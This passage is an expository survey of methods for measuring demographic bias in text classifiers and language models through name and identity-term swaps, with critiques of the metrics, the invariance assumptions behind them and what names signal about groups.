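Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures of spread they tried were too high, including the difference between the highest and lowest group. The excess grew with the number of groups, partly because more groups meant fewer people in each. On real income data, the uncorrected variance indicated that a model's rate of correctly identifying high earners differed by race and by age. After they corrected for random error, the data were compatible with no difference.

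This is probably a minor problem for the 2019 averages. If, for example, a name's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across comments, its average over 1,000 comments has a standard error of about 0.0016. Errors of that size are far too small to explain the gap of 0.05 between the extreme names on Reddit. The problem would matter much more in a test with 20 comments, where the standard error would be about 0.011.

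### What LabelDist counts

Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated LabelDist for the toxicity model at many thresholds and found values between 0.10 and 0.40. They took this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label when a name replaces the pronoun.

Jaccard distance counts comments that gain a label after the swap as well as comments that lose one. Suppose a classifier flags 100 comments before the swap and 110 after it, and 95 comments are in both sets. The two sets contain 115 different comments in total, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 95/115 = 0.17. Only 5 of the 100 comments flagged at first lost their label, while 15 others gained one.

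The same value can therefore describe very different situations. In each row of this table, the classifier flags 100 comments before the swap:

| Comments that lose the label | Comments that gain it | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 67 | 0.40 |

The paper's interpretation is right for the top row, where the name only makes comments look less toxic. If comments gain and lose the label equally often, values of 0.10 to 0.40 mean that between 5% and 25% of the flagged comments lose it. In the bottom row, no flagged comments lose the label. A site that deletes flagged comments would publish 40 more comments in the top row's case and delete 67 more in the bottom row's. Its operators would learn more from separate counts of labels lost and gained than from the distance.

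LabelDist was also high at high thresholds, which Prabhakaran and colleagues found notable because names had less effect on the scores of very toxic comments. A likely reason is that few comments reach a high threshold. If a classifier flags 10 comments and changing the name removes two from the flagged set and adds two others, the distance is 4/12, or 0.33. The same four changes among 200 flagged comments give a distance of 0.02. A high value may therefore reflect a small number of flagged comments rather than a strong effect of names.

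LabelDist is an average over names, so it also doesn't measure the chance that a comment would flip for at least one name on the list. That chance could be much higher, because different names can flip different comments.

### How the measures relate to others

By 2021, researchers had proposed so many bias measures for language processing that it was hard to tell which were really different. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias and found 26 measures that compare how a system performs its task for different groups. They showed that 22 of these are variants of three types of comparison. Measures of all three types need a score for each group, such as an error rate or a probability, and a function that compares the scores, such as a difference or a standard deviation.

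| Type of comparison | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | How far apart are two groups on average? | The difference between average scores for women's and men's names |
| Background | How far is each group from a reference, such as the original sentence? | ScoreSens; the counterfactual token fairness gap |
| Multi-group | Does changing the group have any effect overall? | ScoreDev; ScoreRange |

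LabelDist was one of the four measures that did not fit Czarnowska and colleagues' scheme. They give no reason, but swap-based measures in the scheme make a comparison within each sentence and then average over sentences, whereas LabelDist compares whole sets of sentences.

They also altered the PSA measures slightly. They made ScoreSens an absolute difference, and they replaced the 2019 formulas' score for one fixed class, such as "toxic", with the probability of each sentence's correct label. This version works only on labelled text, so it loses one of PSA's main advantages, which is that it needs no labels.

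To see how the choice of measure affects the result, they tested three models built on RoBERTa, a widely used language model. Two classified sentiment, one as positive or negative and the other as positive, negative or neutral. The third found names of people and places in text. For the sentiment tests, they wrote 60 templates for each of seven attributes, such as religion, age and disability, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences.

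The measures sometimes disagreed completely. For the word "cis", which describes people whose gender matches the one recorded at birth, the two-way classifier mistook positive sentences for negative ones unusually often. But its error rate on negative sentences was no different from its rate for other groups, so a tester who looked only at those sentences would have found no bias. PSA would average the two kinds of sentence together because it has no labels to separate them.

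Statistical tests gave different results from the other measures. The two-way classifier's scores did not differ significantly between templates with women's names and those with men's names (p = 0.87), but the three-way classifier's did (p = 0.000003). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups received equal scores. It does not measure how large the difference is. For nationality, the differences between groups were small by most measures, but the three-way classifier's p-value was about one in 70 trillion.

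Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a bias measure should not depend on how many groups the tester includes. They criticise three popular measures that add up differences without dividing by the right number. ScoreRange is not one of the three, but it breaks the same rule because it grows as names are added to the list.

They advise testers to decide which question they want to answer before picking a measure, and to pick one that reflects the harm they are worried about. For a sentiment classifier, mistaking praise for criticism when a text mentions a certain group may do more damage than the opposite error. They also recommend using at least one measure based on probabilities and one based on final labels, since a probability can shift without changing any label. PSA offers both kinds. Finally, they urge researchers to publish the results for each group, because an average over many groups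 can hide a serious problem with one. ScoreDev can hide problems in the same way, so a low value doesn't rule out a problem with a particular name.

### A comparison with human judgments

None of this shows whether the numbers match what people would call bias. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, tested this while introducing a measure of their own, accumulated prediction sensitivity. Instead of replacing a word, it uses calculus to find how steeply a model's output changes with a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word:

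P = wᵀJv, where J(k, i) = |∂fₖ(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here fₖ(x) is the probability the model gives to class k, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that represent the text. Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one output changes with one input. The weights w set how much each class counts, and the weights v set how much each part of the text counts. To measure gender bias, v should be largest for words that carry information about gender.

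Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of choosing v. One used a list of plainly gendered words, such as "she". The other used a second model, trained to predict the gender associated with a text, and gave more weight to the words that influenced its prediction. The second method can pick up a word like "volleyball" if it occurs mostly in texts about women, whereas a he-she swap would leave the word in place.

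For the comparison, Krishna and colleagues trained one model to guess a person's occupation from a short biography and another to detect toxic comments. They took 900 texts that each model had misclassified and asked at least three crowd workers per text whether the error looked like gender bias. As a guide, they showed the workers examples of biased errors, including a biography of Mary, who had 25 years of experience in data analytics, with the predicted occupation "nurse". They then correlated the majority's answers with several measures.

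| Measure | Correlation with human judgments, occupations | Correlation with human judgments, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all words | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Swapping gendered words, as in Garg and colleagues | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Weights from a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Weights from the gender-guessing model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the numbers that represent each word | 0.441 | 0.374 |

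The new measure did hardly better than a swap when it used a list of gendered words. Most of the improvement came from the gender-guessing model, which suggests that swaps lose accuracy mainly because they change too few words. None of the correlations is strong, though, and the crowd workers agreed with one another only moderately. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for occupations and 0.47 for toxicity.

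The new measure is also harder to use. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot apply it to a commercial system that returns only a score. Its value has no direct meaning, and Krishna and colleagues recommend it only for comparing models that have the same inputs and labels. A ScoreSens of +0.03, by contrast, is 0.03 on the classifier's own scale.

Whether human judgment is the right standard is also debatable. The crowd workers saw a text and a wrong prediction, and had to guess whether gender had caused the error. Predicting "nurse" for a data analyst called Mary fits a stereotype, but the model might have made the same mistake about a man. Changing the name and running the model again would show whether it does.

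## When a changed name should leave the output unchanged

A changed score points to bias only if the correct score stayed the same. PSA takes this for granted: Prabhakaran and colleagues assume that an ideal model would not react to a change of name. Let f*(x) be the score that a correct model would give comment x. The invariance assumption is then

f*(xₙ) = f*(x) for every comment x in X and every name n in N

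A real model's score is the correct score plus an error e(x), so every change that a tester measures has two parts:

f(xₙ) − f(x) = [f*(xₙ) − f*(x)] + [e(xₙ) − e(x)]

The first bracket is the change in output that the new name justifies, and the second is the change in the model's error. A tester sees only their sum. The invariance assumption sets the first bracket to zero.

Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive very different sentiment scores, because the meaning of the comparison depends on who the person was. A model that ignored the names would do perfectly on PSA but misread at least one of the sentences. They argue that although a changed name may justify a different score in a particular sentence, trends across a whole collection of comments still indicate systematic bias.

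### Exceptions that lean the same way

Averaging removes the exceptions only if they are rare or cancel out. Suppose Hitler's name justifies raising the toxicity score by 0.30 in one comment out of ten and justifies no change in the rest. The justified changes alone would add 0.03 to the name's ScoreSens, about as much as the highest values on Reddit in the 2019 experiment. If half of the exceptions justified an increase and the other half an equal decrease, they would add nothing.

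There is little reason to expect such a balance for a notorious name. "You sound just like him", "I would vote for her again" and "He is my hero" all become more offensive when Hitler's name replaces the pronoun. Some comments, such as "You are nothing like him", become less offensive, but these are probably fewer. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the two brackets together.

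The 2019 list of controversial people makes the problem worse because a name with a strong reputation is more likely to change what a comment means. For example, politicians' names raised toxicity scores more than musicians' names did, which could reflect an unfair association, a justified one, or both.

Comments whose scores should change with the name distort ScoreDev and ScoreRange even more, because both measure spread, which is never negative, so the changes can't cancel out across comments. If one comment in twenty justified a range of 0.80 across the names, those comments would contribute 0.04 to the average, more than a third of the ScoreRange of 0.107 on Reddit.

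Expecting the same score after a name swap is much easier to defend when the people named have similar reputations. Few ordinary comments justify a different score for Katy Perry than for Taylor Swift. If the list of names is more mixed, a tester could ask readers to mark the comments in which the name should affect the score, and then exclude those comments when recalculating the measures.

### Pairs with different correct answers

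Words for groups raise the same difficulty. Garg and colleagues call a pair of texts an asymmetric counterfactual if the two should not receive the same output. "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people on internet forums often use "gay", but not "straight", as an insult. Changing "black power" to "white power" is likely to make a harmless comment toxic. Stereotypes can also make a pair asymmetric, since a remark that repeats an old slur about one group may be merely puzzling about another. A classifier that had to score both versions alike could let the slur through, which would harm the more vulnerable group.

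In the formal definition, one can simply leave asymmetric pairs out of Φ(x), the set of swapped texts, but in practice somebody has to recognise them. Garg and colleagues concede that the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the people who use the system.

Such pairs matter in practice. After training a classifier to ignore identity terms, the researchers found 83 toxic comments that it missed but their original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these comments had an asymmetric counterfactual.

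### Restricting the test to safer cases

Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. Most swaps should leave a harmless comment harmless, except the few that turn it into an attack on a vulnerable group. But when a comment is toxic because of the group it attacks, most swaps should lower its toxicity score. Garg and colleagues measured the average score gap between swapped texts separately for non-toxic and toxic comments, and also for template sentences whose adjective determines whether they are toxic.

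| Texts | Average gap, 35 identity terms | Average gap, a smaller set of other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments, non-toxic | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Real comments, toxic | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Templates, non-toxic | 0.180 | not reported |
| Templates, toxic | 0.061 | not reported |

The first column fits their reasoning, since the gap is largest for real toxic comments, where the identity term may make the comment toxic, and smallest for toxic templates, where it never does. But with the other terms, the gap is slightly smaller for toxic comments than for non-toxic ones, so the rule is plausible but not well established.

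Testing only on harmless comments also has serious drawbacks. It cannot show whether a filter catches abuse of Muslims as reliably as abuse of Christians, and catching abuse is half of the filter's job. It requires labels, which PSA was designed to do without. It also doesn't carry over easily to sentiment, where asymmetric pairs may not divide as neatly by label.

Garg and colleagues also limited the comments to ten words or word fragments, because a swap in a short text is more likely to make sense. The limit does little to exclude asymmetric cases, since "That's so gay" has only three words. It also doesn't rule out nonsense. If a tester changes "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church", they have to change "church" too for the sentence to make sense. The limit also excludes longer comments, in which much more context besides the name or identity term can affect the output.

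Another filter uses a language model as a rough test of whether a swap preserves meaning. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) argues that words for groups are part of what defines hate speech, so a classifier should give equal outputs only where the swap leaves the meaning unchanged. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. A sentence that links Muslims to terrorism should become less likely when it names another group, and the filter then drops the pair.

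This method can use toxic comments as well as harmless ones, but GPT-2's associations then determine which sentences the test covers. If GPT-2 and the classifier learned the same stereotype from similar text, the filter may remove the sentences that would reveal it. The filter's result also depends on which version of a sentence is the original. If the original links Buddhists to terrorism, GPT-2 will probably rate the version about Muslims as more likely, so the filter keeps a pair that it would have rejected if the original had been about Muslims.

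A tester can choose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who asks, rather than filter existing text. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this for advice on health, salaries and law in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They started from 501 questions and varied the symptoms, jobs and places to produce 14,440. In one question, a user has lost weight for no clear reason and asks whether to see a doctor. In another, a user has a job offer from a technology company in Seattle and asks what salary to request. In a third, a user works more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law.

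The researchers used only medical and legal cases in which race and gender make no difference, and the salary questions included every legitimate reason for higher or lower pay. They could therefore count any difference between groups as bias.

The argument is strong for overtime law but a little weaker for salaries, because an adviser who believed employers make lower first offers to women might tell a woman to ask for more. The answers also had to be "yes", "no" or a single number, so differences in tone or explanation could not appear. By design, the questions don't test whether a model adapts properly when a user's group does matter.

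For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They sorted the pairs under a policy written with domain experts. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. Anyone who labels a pair "dependent" must specify what should differ between the responses.

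This is the most flexible of the restrictions, and it makes the judgement visible. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is still open to dispute. They plan to publish the pairs but not their scoring rubrics or how they divided the data, because they don't want to set a ground truth about which prompts deserve equal responses. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to check the decisions behind the results.

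### Changing a word and changing a race

All these restrictions assume that a tester can change a person's apparent group and hold everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects that assumption for race. She attacks the view that discrimination is the effect of race alone, which could be found by changing the race of one of two otherwise identical people and comparing how others treat them. She argues that race is a system of social meanings produced by slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, not a separate trait like freckles. In her view, race affects how people interpret everything else about a person.

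She illustrates the difficulty with two applicants, one Black and one white, who each list a high-school diploma. Schools in Black neighbourhoods have been neglected in many American cities, so an employer may read the diploma as a sign of a worse education when the applicant seems to be Black. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but that may prompt other assumptions. In her view, the experiment compares applicants of different races with formally identical credentials, not identical people.

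Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such experiments as evidence of discrimination. She describes discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "coward" that both describe and judge. A résumé experiment persuades people because they already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response.

The same design is much less conclusive where people don't share that belief. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear. In the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that a certain Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 95% chance if treated as African-American. She points out that even someone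 who accepts that estimate still has to decide whether the policy was wrong.

Garg and colleagues cite her article and reply that they change words in a text, not the identities of people. Their reply is convincing as a claim about cause and effect. The researcher can run the classifier on two versions of a comment that differ only in the changed word, so that word must have caused any consistent difference in score.

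But the reply doesn't address her point about meaning. A swap can change what the surrounding words mean, just as it can change what the diploma means, and their own paper includes the example "That's so gay." Knowing that a word changed the output also doesn't establish that the change was wrong.

In a related reply, social scientists study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. A résumé experiment changes what the employer believes about the applicant, which is easy to manipulate. In their later article *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss this view, which they describe as dominant. They note that researchers often equate such an effect with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination, and that some Supreme Court justices define the category as an outcome caused by race. If the effect of perceived race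 is the same as disparate treatment, a single experiment could establish or discredit a claim in court.

Despite this objection, swapping names is useful because it can reveal when a model treats people differently. When a swap reveals a difference, the tester needs a separate argument that those people deserved the same treatment.

### When fairness requires a difference

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that researchers too often treat any distinction between groups as unfair. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women, and a model that denied this in order to treat the sexes alike would be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32, including Kiritchenko and Mohammad's template sentences.

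They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four concern facts: religious populations, the make-up of occupations, American law and grounds for asylum. The other four concern values: which assumptions are more harmful, which offensive remarks are more harmful, when to favour a group in employment, and who may use another culture's symbols. In each set, the correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half.

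| Subject | Right answer picks out a group | Right answer treats both alike |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum from religious persecution, 2014 | Mexico: Protestants have a better case than Catholics | Cambodia: neither Christians nor Buddhists have a case |
| Efforts to raise a group's numbers in a job | Management analysts: yes, for Black Americans | Ticket agents: no extra effort for Black or white Americans |
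| Costume contest with a cash prize | War bonnet: the white American should avoid it | Tiara: the white American and the Lakota tribal member may both wear it |

They scored models with two measures. For the questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong one, and C the number that treat both alike. For the other questions, let D and E be the numbers of answers that wrongly pick the first or the second group. Then

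DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware measures how often a model makes a distinction it should make. CtxtAware falls when the model also makes distinctions it should not. A model that always picked the right group in the first half of the questions, but picked a group in every question of the second half too, would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

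In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores, from 0.95 to 1, on two established fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even for questions of fact. Some models gave the correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed it to neither sex when instructed to be unbiased. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, so the models also made more unjustified distinctions.

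Scores can vary widely with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for Gemma 2 9B with 22 versions of the prompt. On the questions about favouring a group in employment, the model's DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. On the questions about harmful assumptions, it never rose above 0.14, far below chance, so the model's failure there does not depend on one particular wording.

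It is also unclear whether models can't recognise relevant differences or merely default to equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue for the second explanation. They tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four sets about values. Their prompt, which asks whether the situation calls for different treatment before asking for the answer, gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

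But their own analysis weakens the conclusion. In the first step, Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as calling for different treatment, when the correct share was half. A model that does this can get a high DiffAware score without distinguishing the questions that call for different treatment from those that don't. In two of the four sets, replacing the model's first-step classifications with the correct ones or with their opposites made little difference to the final answers.

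The questions about values have another limit, because their answer key depends on disputed value judgments. The employment set is based on the assumption that affirmative action is necessary to correct for past discrimination, and an opponent of affirmative action would choose "no additional effort" for every question. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each set and let users leave out sets whose values they reject. They also advise against averaging the eight scores. The factual sets are much harder to dispute and are enough to show that equal outputs can be wrong.

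### What a tester has to argue

A tester has to defend a claim about the correct outputs before calling a measured change bias. Some claims are factual, such as whether the military draft applies to someone, and can be checked against the law. Deciding which of two insults is worse requires a value judgment, which the tester has to state and expect some people to reject. When a model continues "The woman worked as", the correct continuation depends on whether the text should reflect society as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed were of this last type, and they regard differences on such tests as a reason to investigate further.

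The tester then has to argue that the swap changed nothing relevant in the particular text, including the meaning of the words around the name. The change in output must also be larger or more consistent than an awkward sentence or a harmless rewording would cause. Finally, the person named, the commenter or the reader must have a claim to equal treatment.

"I hate Justin Timberlake" and "I hate Rihanna" fit this standard well. Neither sentence depends on anything the singer did, and two commenters who express the same dislike can reasonably expect the same treatment from a filter. The model gave the sentence about Rihanna the lower score. If hostility towards a Black woman does more harm and deserves a higher score, as some might argue, the model's error is even larger than the gap between the two scores.

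Replacing John with Mary in "Could John be drafted in the United States?" cannot be used to measure bias, because the correct answer changes with the name. Counting the changed answer as bias would penalise a model for applying the law correctly.

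## What a name stands for, and tests with other identity terms

If a classifier scores comments about Rihanna too low, the error may come from her lyrics, her fans or news reports about her, so we can't infer from it how the classifier treats Black women in general. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested only the names of famous people but expected PSA to work for groups too. They suggested testing nationality, caste and religion later, because names often indicate all three.

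A tester can measure bias toward a group, rather than toward one person, in two ways. The tester can put an identity term into the sentence, for example by replacing "she" with "a deaf person", or average the results over many ordinary names that are common in the group, so that no single person's reputation decides the outcome. Names are less direct than identity terms because they only suggest the group, and they also carry other information.

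### Phrases for disability

Hutchinson and colleagues, who include two of PSA's three authors, put 56 phrases for people with disabilities into their 1,000 Reddit sentences. As in ScoreSens, they subtracted the original sentence's score from the new one's. They used guidelines from three American organisations to class 22 phrases as recommended, such as "a person with dyslexia", and 34 as non-recommended, such as "a slow learner". For comparison, they added "a person without a disability" and "a normal person".

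On average, recommended phrases raised Perspective's toxicity score by 0.007 and non-recommended ones raised it by 0.057. A Google sentiment classifier showed a different pattern. The table shows the average changes for some categories.

| Type of disability | Toxicity, recommended | Toxicity, non-recommended | Sentiment, recommended | Sentiment, non-recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | +0.02 | +0.14 | -0.14 | -0.01 |
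| Mobility | -0.01 | +0.03 | -0.11 | -0.03 |
| Mental health | +0.02 | +0.07 | -0.03 | -0.15 |
| Hearing | +0.03 | +0.12 | -0.02 | -0.09 |
| Sight | +0.04 | +0.03 | -0.02 | -0.03 |
| None (comparison phrases) | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.05 | -0.02 |

The figure of 0.057 is weak evidence of bias because several non-recommended phrases, such as "a cripple", are slurs or insults that do make a comment more offensive than "she" would. The invariance assumption is much safer for the recommended phrases. Their average effect is small, well below the 0.03 by which some celebrities' names raised toxicity scores in the 2019 test on Reddit comments.

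Some effects are much larger than the average, though. Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A single phrase has more effect in such short sentences, but a website that hid comments scoring 0.5 or more would still hide a plain statement that the writer has a mental illness, even though the average for mental health is only 0.02.

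Recommended phrases for disabilities lowered sentiment by 0.04 on average, but the comparison phrase "a person without a disability" lowered it by 0.05. Much of the average drop may therefore come from the word "disability" or from replacing a pronoun with a long phrase. The larger drops for Down's syndrome and mobility are harder to explain this way.

Hutchinson and colleagues found a likely source of the associations in a public dataset of online comments from Jigsaw. Human raters had labelled 21% of the 4,889 comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were also unusually common in the comments about mental illness. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat any mention of the subject as a sign of abuse, as an earlier classifier did with the word "gay".

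Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, applied the PSA measures to publicly available tools, four for sentiment and two for toxicity. They wrote 1,920 short sentences, such as "I have a blind friend", and compared them with versions that mentioned no group. Clinical terms lowered scores from VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list, by 0.25 on average. Everyday terms such as "deaf" and "autistic" lowered scores from TextBlob, another of the tools, by 0.21.

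Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are biased, but the evidence is uneven. The clinical terms include "depression" and "hearing loss", and a tool that adds up the ratings of single words will probably count "loss" as negative wherever it occurs. The score from Google's tool fell by 0.04 for clinical terms and 0.02 for everyday ones, but by 0.05 for common adjectives such as "good" and "new", which gives little reason to attribute that tool's lower scores to disability.

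### Region, caste and religion in India

Lists of identity groups compiled in the United States leave out many of the divisions that matter elsewhere. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, ran PSA with terms for Indian regions, castes and religions. They drew sentences containing these terms from a large collection of English-language text from Indian news sites and magazines. Where they could, they took the same number of sentences for each term to keep the topics from favouring one group. They then replaced each term with every other term of its kind, so that "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food".

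| Subject | Sentences | Terms with more negative sentiment | Terms with more positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 357 | Mizoram, Telangana | Rajasthan, Gujarat |
| Caste | 1,050 | Dalit, OBC | not reported in words |
| Religion | 1,200 | Muslim, Hindu | Jain, Christian |

Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and OBC stands for "Other Backward Classes", an official category of disadvantaged castes. The sentiment classifier was the default in the widely used Hugging Face software and had been trained on film reviews. Bhatt and colleagues normalised the shifts, so readers can rank the terms within each subject but cannot compare the shifts with those for disability phrases.

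*Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022), a shorter companion paper, summarises the result as more negative sentiment towards marginalised groups, and gives Dalit, OBC and Muslim as examples. This summary fits the caste results well but the religion results only partly, because "Hindu", the term for India's large majority, also lowered the score, while the terms for two small minorities raised it. A classifier trained on American film reviews may have learned these associations from somewhere other than Indian society.

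Equal scores are reasonable to expect for a sentence about food, but not for a question about university admission, because India reserves places for some of these castes and a correct answer has to distinguish between them.

Bhatt and colleagues also showed that the choice of names can change which of two models looks more biased. They had each model complete sentences about a named person and counted the words it used that were linked to the name's gender. A model trained on more Indian text seemed less biased than a general multilingual model when the test used 300 American names, such as Mary and John, but more biased when it used 300 Indian names, such as Pooja and Rahul. The Indian model had learned more about Indian names, including the stereotypes attached to them, which a test with American names could not detect.

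### What a first name carries

What a name indicates depends on the place and the time. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives many examples. Andrea is a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Names in southern India often indicate caste, and many Chinese names lose their link to gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

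Even within one country, names indicate identity more reliably for some groups than for others. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the predictions of name-based software with the self-reported gender and race of nearly 20,000 social-science authors. Depending on the tool, the error rate ranged from 4.6% to 86%. The software misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, but people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean less than 10% of the time.

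Language models do not solve this problem. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models guessed the gender, race and age group of 263 X users from their names alone. They got gender right 94% of the time and age group 35% of the time, with race in between. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found that Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave a race for only half of a large sample of North Carolina voters. A traditional tool was more accurate than Haiku when it also answered only for the half it was most confident about.

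Gautam and colleagues reject any conclusion about real people's identities that rests on names alone. They accept research into what a model associates with a name, but consider tests with imaginary people only "marginally acceptable", because such tests reinforce the belief that names reveal who someone is. A name-swap test falls into both of these categories. Its people are invented, so it cannot misclassify them, but it still needs names that signal the intended group.

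Testers usually pick the names most distinctive of a group, but these can also signal age, religion or nationality. For example, Tonneau and colleagues used three published lists of names. One list of Black women's names contains Bessie, Mamie and Hattie, which sound several generations old, while another contains Jamyah and Taniyah. The lists of white names include Shlomo and Yitzchok, which suggest a religion, and Aoife and Niamh, which suggest Ireland. A model that responds differently to Mamie and Aoife may be responding to age or nationality as well as race.

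### Token length, age and popularity

Names also differ in how a model processes them. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A common name is often one token, while a rare name is split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that white names and men's names were more likely than others to be a single token. A model might treat Black and white names differently because of their length in tokens.

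To separate the two explanations, An and Rudinger chose 686 names that covered four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and lengths of one, two or three tokens. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on the name. They then generated millions of wrong answers and recorded which words helped a wrong answer to fool the model. For a word w and a name n, the success rate is

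SR(w, n) = P(the model picks the wrong answer, given that the answer contains w and the situation mentions n)

For example, the model chose wrong answers containing the word "violent" about 3% of the time when the person was called Nichelle. Each name thus has a profile of these rates for several hundred words. If a model treated two groups of names alike, their profiles would be mixed together, and a simple method that assigns each profile to the more similar group would be right about half the time.

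For BERT, an early Google language model, the method distinguished most pairs of groups with nearly 100% accuracy. It could distinguish Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token, and short names from long ones within the same race and gender. Race and token length therefore each made a difference, although the results were weaker for two other models. Part of the effect of length may be due to how often a name appears in the training text, because rare names tend to have more tokens.

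The method shows that profiles differ consistently, but not how large or harmful the differences are. The number of tokens in a name also depends on the model. Nancy is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2, so names matched in length for one model may be mismatched for another.

Bhetwal and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, compared several properties of names in newer models. Their gap-filling test used sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". In half the rounds, the two names had the same gender but came from different decades, the 1980s and the 2010s. In the other half, they came from the same decade but differed in gender. The paper mentions six models, but its main results cover five, which would account for the 300,000 answers at 60,000 per model.

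The table summarises their statistical model, which estimates how each property changed the odds that a name would be chosen. An effect of zero leaves the odds unchanged, and 0.69 doubles them. A negative value means a model had the opposite preference.

| Preference | Average size, ignoring sign | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Name shown first | 1.83 | 0.91 to 3.09 |
| Women's names | 0.51 | 0.25 to 0.79 |
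| Names from the 1980s | 0.34 | -0.07 to 0.64 |
| More popular names | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| Names more common among white people | 0.12 | -0.06 to 0.19 |

The order of the two names had a larger effect than any property of the names. Race had the smallest effect, and two of the five models slightly preferred names that are less common among white people. The ranking is rough, since the size of each effect depends on the scale used for that property. Some of the age effect is justified, because a person who "just celebrated a 45th birthday" is more likely to have a name that was popular in the 1980s.

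Bhetwal and colleagues found that token length made no difference, but they took their names from the 500 most popular for each gender and decade. This left out the rare names that models split into many pieces, so their finding does not contradict the results for BERT. A tester who includes rare names needs to control for rarity, as a study of Chilean surnames does.

### Four cues for the same group

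The most direct test of names as stand-ins for groups compares them with other signals of the same group. Tonneau and colleagues did this with their 14,440 questions about health, salaries and law, to which a user's race and gender should make no difference. They added four kinds of demographic cue:

- **First names.** A line of stored information told the model the user's name, such as Tyrone. Each of the three lists had 200 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender.
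- **Explicit statements.** A similar line described the user, for example as "a Black male".
- **Dialect.** A language model translated the questions into African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had". A native speaker checked every translated component and corrected 2 of 546.
- **Earlier conversations.** The question followed a real exchange between a chatbot and a user of known race and gender, often on an unrelated subject such as converting a Cadillac to electric power.

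All the combinations together produced 14.8 million prompts, which went to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

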